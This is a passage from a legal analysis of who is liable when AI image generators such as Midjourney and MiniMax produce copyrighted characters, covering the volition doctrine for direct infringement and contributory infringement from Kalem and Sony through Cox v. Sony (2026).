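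The Ninth Circuit kept the volition requirement after *Aereo*. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), Giganews sold access to Usenet and stored users' messages on its servers, including pictures that belonged to Perfect 10. The court held that the users who uploaded and downloaded the pictures had caused the copying. To be directly liable, Giganews would have had to do more than run its system, such as select the material or instigate the copying. Two years later the court applied the same test to the property website Zillow. Zillow was liable for about 3,900 photographs that its staff had selected and tagged for a searchable gallery, but not for thousands that its software had stored automatically when users saved them.

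### Pressing the button or causing the copy

Courts in New York have come close to a rule that only the person who "presses the button" is directly liable. William Sagan bought a collection of bootleg concert recordings, chose which to sell and told his technology chief to put them online. In *ABKCO v. Sagan* (2022), the Second Circuit held that Sagan was not directly liable because no evidence showed that he had pressed the button himself. In a 2024 lecture, *Looking for "The Person Who Actually Presses the Button"*, the copyright lawyer Robert Clarida calls that a dangerous oversimplification. He points out that in the rest of tort law, several people can cause the same harm, and each of them is liable.

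Second Circuit judges disagree about what "volition" means. In a 2019 case about photographs, Judge John Walker, who wrote the *Cartoon Network* opinion, said that volition and causation are different things. Judge Jon Newman replied that "volition" is just another name for tort law's ordinary causation requirement.

The Ninth Circuit has taken Newman's view, so causation is the key issue in the Midjourney case. Under the circuit's model jury instruction, *17.5 Copyright Infringement*, jurors decide only whether the plaintiff owns the copyright and the defendant copied the work. The official comment adds that the plaintiff must show the defendant was the cause of the infringement, quotes *Giganews* on finding "the most important cause", and suggests that judges include causation in the instruction when the parties dispute it.

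In their joint report, Midjourney and the studios dispute whether Midjourney itself makes the copy. Midjourney lists the legal issue as whether the studios can show volitional conduct by Midjourney "as opposed to Midjourney users". The studios list it as whether Midjourney can "shift responsibility" to its subscribers. A jury told only to find the most important cause would have little basis for choosing one, because the training pictures, the trained model and the prompt are all necessary to produce the picture.

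Goranin proposes a jury instruction for generative AI that would treat volition as proximate causation, which asks whether someone's conduct is connected closely enough to the harm to hold them responsible. Goranin thinks this helps juries frame the question but won't decide a case on its own, and that fair use and secondary liability would still matter. The article also considers whether a developer's precautions should count. They could help the vendor, because one that tries to block Darth Vader is less obviously the cause of any Vader image that gets through, and LoopNet's screening counted in its favour. But they could also help the copyright owner by showing that the vendor can decide which characters its users get.

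Any causation test is elastic, which is its weakness. Clarida admits this, quoting a 1920s scholar who called proximate cause the joker in a game of poker. A causation test is still better than the button test, under which a user who types "superhero fight scene" would be the only person who copied Spider-Man.

### The photocopier and the vending machine

Midjourney's best argument is that its subscribers make the copies, as customers do when they use a shop's photocopier. The software generates an image only after a subscriber enters a prompt. It handles every prompt the same way, whether the result is Yoda or a lighthouse, and no employee decides what it will draw. Cablevision and Dish had chosen the channels their customers could record, but the courts still found that neither company made the copies.

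However, a photocopier's customer supplies the picture to be copied, while a user who types "yoda" supplies only a name. According to Loeb & Loeb, the studios stress this difference in their complaint against MiniMax, alleging that outputs include costumes, accessories and backgrounds that the user never specified. Copyright protects exactly that detail, which comes from a model that the vendor built with pictures it collected.

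This is why the studios prefer to call Midjourney a virtual vending machine. The customer presses the button, but the operator stocks the machine. The comparison is close to Scalia's point about Netflix. It also explains why Cablevision is a poor model for Midjourney, because a Cablevision customer recorded a finished programme that someone else had aired.

In *Who Is Liable for Infringing Generative AI Output?* (2025), Sean Pager proposes a legal rule based on this comparison. He argues that the volitional act is assembling a library of copyrighted works and making it available for users to copy. Under his rule, the operator is directly liable if the work was in the training data and the output is substantially similar to it, unless the operator has a defence such as fair use. The user is also liable if the prompt was meant to draw on a particular work.

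There are two objections to this. First, a trained model is not a library in any ordinary sense. The owner of a vending machine knows what is in each slot, but Midjourney's model has no separate, labeled entry for Minions. Second, a vendor that gathers everything has not selected any particular work. Giganews also kept an enormous store of other people's works and charged for access, and the Ninth Circuit held that its users did the copying.

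But Giganews's users had put the works there. Midjourney says it collected its training images from the internet, so its subscribers aren't responsible for Spider-Man being in the collection. This seems to be the studios' strongest point, and it doesn't depend on whether the model is better described as a library or as a set of learned concepts.

The Copyright Office compares an image generator to a hired artist, which is perhaps the closest comparison. If a customer asks an illustrator for a yellow creature in goggles and the illustrator draws a Minion, the illustrator has copied Universal's character, whatever the customer had in mind. *Cartoon Network* weighs against this comparison because it treats a machine differently from an employee. But the court's reason was that a recorder only carries out its customer's command, whereas an image generator has to fill in everything the command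 leaves out.

### Who supplied the character

Under a causation test, the vendor should bear more responsibility the less the user contributes. This gives the example cases a rough order, starting with the one where the vendor has the best defence.

A user who uploads an image of Shrek does resemble someone using a photocopier, because the user supplies the protected expression. If the generator only changes the pose, *Cartoon Network* and *Giganews* both suggest that the user made the copy. Pager's theory is also weaker here, since the output might look like Shrek even if Shrek had never been in the training data. It is less clear who made the copy when the generator has to add something the upload didn't show, such as the back of Shrek's head. If the user instead clicks "animate" on a still that Midjourney generated, the user has supplied only the earlier prompt.

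A user who names a character has at least chosen the work. Typing "Darth Vader" is a lot like picking a programme to record, so a court that follows the Dish decision closely could say that the user made the picture. But the user had no picture of Vader, and the vendor provided all the expression.

Clarida would explain the television cases by saying that the customer's independent choice broke the chain of causation from the company. However, the New York jury instruction that Clarida quotes applies this rule only if a reasonable person would not have foreseen the choice. Midjourney could hardly argue that requests for Darth Vader were unforeseeable. Yet Cablevision obviously foresaw that its customers would record television programmes, which suggests the courts were not applying the ordinary tort rule very strictly. When the user names the character, the cases can fairly be read to support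 holding either the user or the vendor liable, and holding both liable is also defensible.

The answer is the same for the parody of Mickey Mouse as a debt collector, because the user's reason for wanting a picture doesn't affect who made it. The parody matters only for fair use, where a vendor sued as the copier has to rely on its own purpose.

A Minion that the user described without naming is considerably harder for the vendor to defend, because the user supplied only ideas and the generator supplied Universal's expression of them. Midjourney would reply that some of these users are deliberately avoiding the word "Minion". That is a good reason to hold those users liable, but it doesn't reduce the vendor's part. Midjourney's system does the same thing whether the user is avoiding the word or has never seen aMinion, so it would be odd for the vendor's liability to depend on that difference.

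The case for direct liability is strongest when the tool draws Spider-Man for a user who didn't ask for him. A. Feder Cooper's *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) discusses an almost identical example, in which a user types "heroic princesses" and gets Elsa and Anna from *Frozen*. The user is innocent, and the model has narrowed the possible pictures down to one that infringes. If the Ninth Circuit's test is about who selected the material, the user certainly didn't select it. The vendor can still argue that it didn't select Spider-Man either, so evidence of how often the prompt produces him could matter. Once in ten thousand attempts looks like an accident, but if he appears one time in three, the vendor has built a system that draws Spider-Man.

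Vendors sometimes type the prompts themselves. If MiniMax's own staff made the superhero pictures and videos in its advertisements, no user made the copies and the volition defence is unavailable. Midjourney's liability for its Explore gallery is less clear. The studios treat the gallery as a separate infringement, a public display by Midjourney on its own website. If the gallery fills automatically, Midjourney can rely on *Giganews*, but if employees choose what to feature, the Zillow decision points towards liability.

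With a downloadable model, the vendor has a much better defence. Stability AI is not running anything when someone generates a Minion on a home computer, so it is more like the manufacturer of the photocopier than the copy shop. Judge William Orrick, who is hearing a suit by artists against Stability AI and three other companies, said in 2024 that whether the claim was for direct infringement or inducement "depends on how Stable Diffusion works" and on how other people implement it, according to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024). The plaintiffs can get round this defence if a court decides that the model file itself contains copies of their works, because distributing the file is then the vendor's own act, whoever writes the prompts.

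### If neither of them copied

A court could also find that neither the user nor the vendor acted with volition, in which case the secondary claims would fail too. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* treats that consequence as a reason to reject such a finding. Clarida has the same worry about the button test, and imagines defendants arguing that the AI pressed the button and chose the work. Clarida proposes applying traditional strict liability, under which courts held whoever kept dynamite or a wild animal responsible without asking whether the dynamite or animal had volition.

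In *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?* (2024), the legal scholar Michael Goodyear proposes holding users responsible when they deliberately seek an infringing output or work around safeguards, and developers responsible when they offer a system that is almost guaranteed to infringe most of the time. In most other cases, Goodyear thinks no human acted with volition, because neither the user nor the developer can predict the particular output. The law should then treat the AI system as an artificial legal person and the direct infringer, with users and developers only secondarily liable. A developer who learned of a specific problem would have to take steps to stop similar infringements, which Goodyear calls "notice and revision".

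Goodyear's scheme is attractive because it spares developers who try hard to prevent infringement and still gives copyright owners someone to pursue. One reply in the same magazine's *AI and Copyright Law* objects that making the system a legal person adds needless complexity. It would leave responsibility with the user instead, which works when the user names the character but seems unfair to someone who only asked for a superhero fight.

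Goodyear's premise is also weak for famous characters. A developer may not be able to predict an image's exact pixels, but can easily predict that the prompt "Darth Vader" will produce Darth Vader. The scheme also relies on holding developers secondarily liable when they know about infringement and contribute to it, and the Supreme Court has since made that liability much harder to establish.

### Calls to rethink the rule after *Cox*

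In March 2026, *Cox v. Sony* narrowed contributory infringement, which has made the volition requirement far more important. The law professor Guy Rub wrote shortly afterwards that plaintiffs might now rely more on direct liability, and that courts would then have to revisit the volition doctrine. He called it "somewhat fragile" because it has little basis in the text of the Act, no clear endorsement from the Supreme Court and an uneven record in the lower courts. Aaron Moss's essay *Cox and Effect*, as summarised in Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026), predicts that volitional conduct will be the next battleground in AI copyright cases.

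Copyhype, a blog about copyright law, goes further and argues that courts should change the rule. Scalia defended volition as a way to "channel the claims" into the right category, assuming that a company that wasn't a direct infringer might still be secondarily liable. If *Cox* has weakened secondary liability, Copyhype argues, courts should reconsider their narrow definition of direct infringement. It says they should drop the button test, accept that a copy can have several causes, and count designing and operating an automated system as one of them. It also argues that copyright owners should be able to sue whoever can prevent the infringement most cheaply.

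If an image tool produces a copyrighted character the user didn't ask for, the vendor is clearly the one making the copy. If the user asked for the character by name, it might be the user, who can easily avoid the problem by not typing "Darth Vader".

One objection is that this could undo *Cox*, because a company that the Supreme Court has just protected from contributory liability would face strict liability for the same conduct, without proof of intent. Copyhype answers that internet providers that indiscriminately carry everyone's data could remain exempt, and that the statutory safe harbours still apply. That distinction is reasonable. The case against image generators also doesn't depend on *Cox* having changed anything, because image generators make the pictures they deliver, while Netcom and Giganews only transmitted or stored pictures that others had made.

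### No ruling on a generator yet

As of December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether the vendor or the user of an image generator makes the copy. Clifford Chance reported in July that there had been no final US decision on liability in any AI copyright case, even in a trial court. (Some foreign courts have treated the operator as the infringer.)

The May 2026 ruling against MiniMax comes closest to answering this question. Judge Stanley Blumenfeld let the direct infringement claim proceed for outputs as well as training, and reproduced one of the studios' examples, showing R2-D2 and C-3PO, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (2026). He found it plausible that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted". But Loeb & Loeb's summary lists MiniMax's objections as jurisdiction, ownership of copyright in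 the characters, and the adequacy of the studios' theory of infringement, and mentions no ruling on volition. The decision is mildly encouraging for the studios, but it doesn't settle who made the copies.

The most direct test of this defence may come from Perplexity, whose AI search engine answers questions with text drawn partly from news sites. In November 2025 it raised the defence against Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster, arguing that under Second Circuit law the end user supplies the volitional conduct (Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025)). In February 2026 it told a New York court that any infringing outputs resulted from users' queries and not from "any volitional conduct by Perplexity" (Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026)). It filed a new motion in April, and by August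 was making a similar argument against CNN, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. No decision on the defence has been reported.

In *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield*, the intellectual property lawyer Nate Garhart (2026) expects the "no volition" argument to fail at the pleading stage and calls its later prospects uncertain. A Cablevision customer recorded one identified programme, whereas Perplexity's system finds, selects and writes the answer to a customer's question. Garhart thinks a court could treat the design of such a system as the volitional act, even though nobody at the company chose a particular article. Perplexity would reply that it built a general-purpose tool and that any close copying results incidentally from what the user typed.

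Perplexity also blames "highly atypical, litigation-driven" queries for the copying. Midjourney would have a harder time making that argument because its subscribers have entered tens of millions of prompts associated with the studios' works.

Perplexity won on a related issue in August 2026, though the case concerned computer-access law, not copyright. Amazon objected to a Perplexity browser that could use Amazon's website on a customer's behalf. The Ninth Circuit held that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon and that the software was only a tool. *When the machine gets you in trouble*, a post on the law blog internetcases, suggests that such cases depend on how specific the user's instruction was, whether the company built its system to produce the disputed result, and how much the company engineered the steps leading to it. Midjourney will probably cite the ruling. But the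 court relied on the fact that only the customer's browser, and never Perplexity's servers, contacted Amazon's servers directly. Midjourney's own system, by contrast, generates the picture and delivers it to the user.

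## Contributory infringement from the video recorder to Cox v. Sony

If a court decides that the user made the picture of Darth Vader, Disney can still sue the vendor for contributory infringement. The Copyright Act does not expressly create this kind of liability. Judges developed it over about a century, mostly by asking how much a company must know about other people's copying and how much it must want that copying to happen. In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided that knowing about the copying is not enough to make a company liable.

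### Ben Hur and the liquor seller

The Kalem Company, an early film producer, hired someone to read the novel *Ben Hur* and write out scenes that actors could perform without words. It filmed the scenes and sold the films to distributors, and theatres showed them to the public. Kalem had no licence from the book's publisher. When the publisher sued, Kalem replied that it had only sold films and that other people had put on the shows.

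Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Supreme Court in 1911, rejected this defence. Kalem had promoted the film as "Positively the Most Superb Moving Picture Spectacle Ever Produced in America", so it had "not only expected but invoked by advertisement" the infringing performances. Public showings were also the most obvious use for the films, and the use Kalem had made them for.

Holmes thought the seller of an ordinary product would be a harder case. An earlier court had held that a liquor seller who merely knew or supposed that a buyer would use the liquor illegally was not responsible for what the buyer did. Holmes didn't have to decide where copyright liability began, because Kalem was clearly liable. In *Cox*, more than a century later, the Court relied on that remark about the liquor seller.

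### Knowledge plus a material contribution

The test that courts used for most of the last 50 years came from a dispute about concert programmes. Columbia Artists Management arranged performances for musicians. It asked them which pieces they would play, printed the programmes and sold them to its local organisations, which handed them out at concerts. Some of the music was in copyright. According to Judge Solomon (1970), in *Gershwin Pub. Corp. v. Columbia Artists Management, Inc*, the music licensing society ASCAP brought the suit as a test case to find out whether the company could avoid paying licence fees.

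In 1971 the Second Circuit held that a person who knows of the infringing activity and "induces, causes or materially contributes to the infringing conduct of another" is contributorily liable. Under this test, the copyright owner did not have to prove that the defendant wanted anyone to infringe.

The *Gershwin* test suited copyright owners because they could give a defendant the required knowledge of infringement by sending a letter. The letters that Disney and Universal sent to Midjourney before suing would have been very useful evidence under that test.

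### What the Betamax could do

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder. They argued that people were using it to copy the studios' programmes and that Sony was liable for supplying it. Surveys by both sides found that most owners mainly recorded programmes to watch once later, though many had also built up libraries of tapes. The Ninth Circuit ruled against Sony, reasoning that the machine was made for copying television programmes, virtually all of which are copyrighted.

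The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1984 by five votes to four. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) recounts that the justices first voted five to four against Sony. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor then had second thoughts, and she changed sides after the Court heard the case again.

In *Opinion of the Majority in Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios*, Justice John Paul Stevens borrowed a rule from patent law. A patent owner can stop others from selling a part made specially for an infringing machine, but not a "staple article of commerce", an ordinary product that also has substantial lawful uses. Blocking sales of such a product would give the owner control over trade in something the patent doesn't cover. Stevens saw the same danger in the studios' suit. Their programmes made up well under ten per cent of what was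 on television, yet they wanted an injunction against the Betamax and suggested that a continuing royalty would also be acceptable.

Stevens therefore held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax had two such uses. The first was taping with the copyright owner's permission. Representatives of the major sports leagues testified that they had no objection to home taping, as did Fred Rogers, who presented a children's programme. A Los Angeles educational station allowed at least some taping of 62 of the 107 programmes in its guide. The second was taping without permission to watch a programme later, which the Court held was fair use.

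The rule favors manufacturers because it depends on what a product can do, not on what most customers do with it. It is also vague. Ochoa points out that Stevens worded the standard three different ways in three consecutive sentences, and Stevens expressly declined to say how much lawful use would be enough.

Stevens gave two further reasons for treating Sony leniently, and neither fits a hosted image generator very well. First, Kalem had supplied the story of *Ben Hur* along with the means of showing it, whereas Sony sold a recorder and the studios broadcast the programmes. Second, Sony's only contact with its customers was at the sale. Stevens contrasted this with earlier cases in which the defendant had a continuing relationship with the infringer and could control the use of the work.

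### File sharing and proof of intent

The next defendants did have continuing contact with their users. Napster kept a central index of the music files on its users' computers so they could find and copy each other's songs. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit held that Napster could be contributorily liable if it learned of specific infringing files and failed to act. Napster couldn't comply with the resulting court order, so it shut down.

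Grokster and StreamCast tried to avoid Napster's fate by giving away file-sharing software that needed no central index. Neither company could control how people used the software, and most used it to infringe copyright. The Ninth Circuit thought the Betamax rule protected both companies anyway, since people could also use the software to share files lawfully.

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court disagreed and explained the Betamax case as a decision about intent. A court may not presume that a company intends infringement merely because it sells a product that some customers misuse, but the court should consider any other evidence of intent. The Court then took a second rule from patent law, inducement. A company is liable if it distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" and shows that object through clear statements or other active steps.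 Advertising an infringing use is the standard example, and explaining to customers how to infringe is another.

The Court relied on three kinds of evidence that Grokster and StreamCast had this object:

- Both companies went after former Napster users, whom they knew to be looking for infringing music.
- Neither company tried to develop filters or any other way of reducing infringement. (A footnote warned that this could not prove intent on its own.)
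- Both earned their money from advertisements shown to people using the software, so more use meant more revenue.

The pursuit of Napster's users is by far the most damaging item on this list. Many lawful businesses earn more when people use their products more, and few manufacturers try hard to stop customers from misusing their products. But the Court found the unlawful purpose "unmistakable" only when it considered all three items together.

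*Grokster* seemed to give copyright owners another way to prove contributory infringement while leaving the *Gershwin* test in place. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit held that the operator of a computer system could be liable if it actually knew that specific infringing material was available on the system, could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, and kept providing access. Until *Cox*, a California vendor that ignored a studio's letter would have had good reason to worry about liability under that rule.

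### 163,148 notices

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony's music business and other record companies hired a firm called MarkMonitor to look for people sharing their songs illegally. MarkMonitor could trace the sharing to a particular internet connection, though not to the person using it. In 2013 and 2014, it sent Cox 163,148 notices.

Cox warned a subscriber, by email or otherwise, after the second notice. After further notices it cut off access until the subscriber responded, and later until the subscriber called and heard a warning. After 13 notices, Cox could permanently end the service. It did this to only 32 subscribers in the whole period, while disconnecting hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The record companies also had statements from Cox employees who complained about the notices and preferred to protect the company's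 revenue. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement that MarkMonitor identified.

A federal jury in Virginia sided with the record companies in 2019, as Greg Stohr reported in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. It found Cox contributorily and vicariously liable for wilful infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 per work. The Fourth Circuit threw out the vicarious verdict because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement, and ordered a new trial on damages. But it upheld the contributory verdict because Cox had known which accounts were involved and had kept serving them.

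On 25 March 2026, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that Cox was not contributorily liable. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, said that a company that provides a service is contributorily liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the company induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to infringement.

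Thomas drew both routes from older cases. Kalem and Grokster had induced infringement through specific acts of encouragement, while the Betamax was not tailored to infringement because it had substantial lawful uses. Neither knowing that customers will infringe nor failing to stop them proves intent.

The case was easy to decide on those terms. The record companies had no evidence that Cox had promoted infringement, and Cox's warnings and suspensions suggested that it had tried to discourage infringement. Internet access also has many lawful uses.

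Thomas allowed only two routes because Congress usually says so when it wants to make one person liable for another's wrong, and the Copyright Act does not. The Court was therefore "loath to expand" liability beyond its own precedents. Patent law does have express provisions for such liability, and the law professor Dennis Crouch (2026) notes in *Knowledge Isn't Enough* that the two routes match them.

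Ochoa thinks this reasoning ignores Congress's intent. The 1976 Act gives copyright owners the exclusive right "to do and to authorize" certain acts, and according to the accompanying House report, Congress included the words "to authorize" to avoid any doubt about the liability of contributory infringers. Ochoa also traces the word "tailored" to its supposed source, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's concurrence in *Grokster*. Ginsburg never used the word, wrote for only three justices, and didn't suggest that the two kinds of liability she described were the only ones.

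Thomas didn't mention *Gershwin*. The law professor Laura Heymann, who co-wrote a brief in the case, objects to this in Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should’ve Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026). Hundreds of lower courts had relied on *Gershwin*, and they must now work out whether they may still cite it. Heymann still thinks that Cox deserved to win and that intent is the right thing to look for.

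*Gershwin*'s "materially contributes" test seems unlikely to have survived. Thomas twice used the word "only", and the Court reversed a Fourth Circuit ruling that had applied *Gershwin*. Less than two weeks later, the Court also set aside a similar Fifth Circuit ruling against another internet provider, Grande, and told the lower court to reconsider.

Heymann also asks whether a rule about "services" covers goods. The answer should make little difference for a downloadable model, because the Betamax was a product and its maker won.

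### Sotomayor's aiding and abetting

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had ruled out too many forms of liability. In *Grokster*, the Court had said that the Betamax decision was never meant to exclude other fault-based liability from the common law, which is judge-made law. Sotomayor would have applied one form of it, aiding and abetting, which covers someone who knowingly helps another person commit a wrong and intends the help to succeed.

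Unlike the majority, Sotomayor would sometimes let a plaintiff prove intent through knowledge alone. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, can be liable for the shooting even if they didn't want it to happen. But the knowledge has to be specific. In 2025 the Court rejected Mexico's claim against American gun makers, who knew that some of their guns reached drug cartels but not which dealers were supplying them.

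Cox similarly did not know who was infringing. A notice identified the connection used, but the infringer could have been anyone in the household, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some connections served hospitals, university housing, or smaller internet providers with thousands of customers of their own. Sotomayor concluded that Cox had at most been indifferent, which is not enough for aiding and abetting.

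The disagreement between the justices, which Ronald Mann calls narrow in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, did not change the result for Cox, but it might have decided a case against the vendor of a hosted service. Midjourney can learn far more easily than Cox which account is asking for Darth Vader. Under Sotomayor's approach, a studio could argue that a vendor with that information intended to help the user infringe. Under the majority's approach, that argument fails unless the studio can also prove that the vendor induced infringement or tailored its service to it.

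Sotomayor's other objection was about the safe harbour that Congress created in 1998 in section 512 of the Copyright Act. It protects an internet provider from damages if, among other things, the provider has a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Congress meant it to give providers a reason to act against piracy without making them chase every instance of it. Cox couldn't use the safe harbour because an earlier ruling had found that it did not properly carry out its own policy.

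If a provider isn't liable for serving known infringers, it has little reason to qualify for the safe harbour. Sotomayor wrote that the majority "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". She imagined a customer telling a provider that he needs a new connection because his last provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the new provider could sign him up without risk. Cox's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would do nothing under Cox's preferred rule.

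Thomas replied that section 512 creates defences and does not make anyone liable. The section provides that failing to qualify for the safe harbour must not count against a company that argues its conduct was lawful. This reading is correct, but it does not explain why Congress would have offered providers a defence they didn't need.

The worry is more serious for internet access providers than for companies that store users' files. Ochoa expects hosting websites to keep removing material when copyright owners complain, because the safe harbour also protects them from direct and vicarious liability, neither of which requires intent.

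### Selling a product and running a service

Ochoa's most important criticism is that the majority treated a service like a product. After Sony sold a Betamax, it had no further dealings with the buyer. It knew that some buyers would infringe but could not know which. A service provider deals with the same customers month after month. It may know nothing about them at the start, but it can find out which ones infringe, and then it has to decide whether to keep serving them.

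The cases that Thomas cited for the rule that knowledge isn't enough did not require the Court to decide whether a company may keep serving particular customers after learning that they infringe. Holmes's liquor seller was an aside in a case about a company that had advertised the infringement. Stevens was discussing a manufacturer with only a general awareness that customers might infringe. The footnote in *Grokster* was about failing to take precautions. Stevens also remarked that Sony did not supply the Betamax to "identified individuals known by it to be engaging in continuing infringement", which suggests that he regarded supplying such people as a different situation.

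In trademark law, continuing to supply a known infringer is enough for liability. Ochoa points out that this test, which the Supreme Court itself set, is virtually identical to the one it rejected for copyright in *Cox*. But Justice Stevens had already refused to apply the trademark test to copyright, so the inconsistency predates *Cox*.

The best reply to Ochoa is that a continuing relationship gives a company more knowledge and control, but neither is the same as wanting customers to infringe. All nine justices agreed that contributory infringement requires intent. The law already deals with control through vicarious liability, which also requires the company to profit directly from the infringement. If continuing to serve a known infringer were enough for contributory liability, a copyright owner who could not prove direct profit could still recover by calling the claim contributory. The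 record companies had done that in the Fourth Circuit. Analog's *Observations on Cox v. Sony* (2026) similarly describes the decision as a persuasive affirmation of precedent.

The majority can also reply on practical grounds that Cox could do very little about a known infringer except cut off the connection for everyone who used it. Ochoa agrees that losing internet access is too harsh a penalty for alleged infringement. This reply is much weaker for an image generator, because Midjourney can refuse a single prompt and keep the customer. The majority therefore has a respectable doctrinal answer to Ochoa, but the best policy reason for its rule applies to companies like Cox and not to companies that generate images on request.

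### The two questions for a copyright owner

Besides an infringing user, a studio that brings a contributory claim now needs a "yes" to at least one of these questions:

1. Did the vendor actively encourage users to infringe, through specific acts?
2. Does the service lack any substantial or commercially significant lawful use?

Neither question is about what the vendor knew, so a studio's warning letter now does little by itself to establish liability. Ochoa predicts that copyright owners will try to make knowledge relevant again under the first question, by arguing that a company that knows of specific infringements and carries on must intend them. Taken literally, *Cox* rules out that argument unless the company also acted to promote infringement.

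Advertisements and instructions to users are the clearest evidence of encouragement. The Court in *Grokster* also relied on missing filters and revenue that grows with use, but it is less certain how much weight that evidence still carries. Thomas described the case mainly in terms of promotion and marketing but did not reject the rest of it, and Sotomayor repeated all three kinds of evidence. A studio can therefore still point to missing filters and revenue, provided it also has stronger evidence.

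A studio would find it very hard to win on the second question. The Ninth Circuit had treated copying copyrighted programmes as the main use of the Betamax, but Sony still won because the machine was capable of substantial lawful use. A vendor whose customers mostly draw famous characters could lose on this question only if the tool's lawful uses were too small to count as substantial, and the Supreme Court has never defined that threshold.

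## Contributory infringement applied to image generators

Since *Cox*, a vendor's own advertisements matter more than the warning letters it receives. MiniMax appears to be the only image-generator vendor to which a court has applied the new rule. It had advertised with the studios' characters, and the court denied its motion to dismiss. The outcome of Midjourney's attempt to end the same claim is less certain, because the studios have less evidence that it encouraged infringement.

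### MiniMax's advertisements

MiniMax's Singapore company, Nanonoble, asked the court to dismiss the contributory claim less than three weeks after *Cox*. Nanonoble argued that Hailuo AI was not tailored to infringement and that the company had not induced anyone to infringe, according to AI Law Wiki's *Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026*. Law360 reported that the defendants also called it "ironic" that a case about artificial intelligence was "entirely artificial". They presumably said this because the studios' lawyers had made most of the sample videos.

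MiniMax's advertisements for Hailuo were harder to dismiss. The complaint by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. reproduces one from Hailuo's official Instagram account showing the Joker, another promoting the app with videos of Groot, Rocket Raccoon, Spider-Man and Supergirl, and a third from MiniMax's WeChat page showing a Minion. The studios also allege "paid partnerships" with Instagram users who advertised Hailuo with generated images of the characters. *AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) adds that MiniMax sponsored tutorials on making videos such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park".

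On 22 May 2026, Judge Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the studios' contributory infringement claim against MiniMax. According to Loeb & Loeb's summary of the order, the studios had alleged that MiniMax trained its model on their characters and then used those characters to advertise what the model could reproduce. These allegations were enough to support the claim because such targeted advertising was an affirmative step to induce infringement. The judge wrote that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement", as quoted in MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026).

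The ruling fits the older cases well. Kalem lost in 1911 because it had advertised the infringing use of its film, and an image generator's advertisement showing Spider-Man likewise invites users to generate the character. The tutorials may be even better evidence, since the Court in *Grokster* treated instructions on how to infringe as a classic form of inducement.

The slogan "Hollywood studio in your pocket" is much weaker evidence, because people can make original films in a studio. Sony's advertisements urged customers to use the Betamax to "record favorite shows" or "build a library", and the Supreme Court said in *Grokster* that neither use was necessarily infringing.

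Judge Blumenfeld accepted the sample videos that the studios' lawyers made as plausible evidence of what Hailuo produces when someone asks for a character. The videos can't show what MiniMax intended, since MiniMax had no say in what the lawyers typed. A studio with many accurate videos of its characters but no advertisements would still have a weak inducement claim.

Because the ruling came at the pleading stage, MiniMax can still dispute nearly all of this. It might show that the Instagram users chose the characters themselves, or that few Americans saw the advertisements. The second point could matter for the Minion on WeChat, because most WeChat users are in China and the US Copyright Act generally doesn't cover infringement abroad.

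It is also unclear how many works MiniMax could be liable for on the basis of a few advertisements. The advertisements described above show six characters, while the complaint identifies dozens. If a user made a picture of Shrek, MiniMax could argue that its Joker advertisement was unrelated to that picture.

A 2013 Ninth Circuit decision, *Columbia Pictures v. Fung*, suggests that this answer would fail. Gary Fung ran websites that helped people find pirated films. He posted a list of current box-office hits and asked users to upload files that would let others download them. The court held that someone who offers a service with the clear intent that people use it to infringe is liable for infringement committed through it. It did not limit liability to the films Fung had named. Since statutory damages depend on the number of works infringed, the same rule could greatly increase what MiniMax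 owes.

### Midjourney's motion

Midjourney filed its motion against the contributory claim in July 2026. Because Midjourney is asking for judgment on the written pleadings, the judge must still assume that the studios' factual allegations are true.

Midjourney starts from the rule in *Cox* that an online service is not contributorily liable merely because some users exploit it to infringe, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). That rule is settled, so the studios must show that Midjourney either tailored its service to infringement or induced it.

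Tailoring is the easier of the two for Midjourney to answer. Midjourney's *Defendant’s Answer to Complaint* (2025) calls the platform "an instrument for user expression" that helps create images only when users direct it to. Even if Judge Kronstadt does not accept Midjourney's figures on how rarely its users draw famous characters, a generator that will draw any lighthouse or birthday card obviously has substantial lawful uses.

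The dispute is therefore mainly about inducement. Midjourney argues that the studios have not alleged any affirmative encouragement. According to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026), the company says there is no evidence that it displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it.

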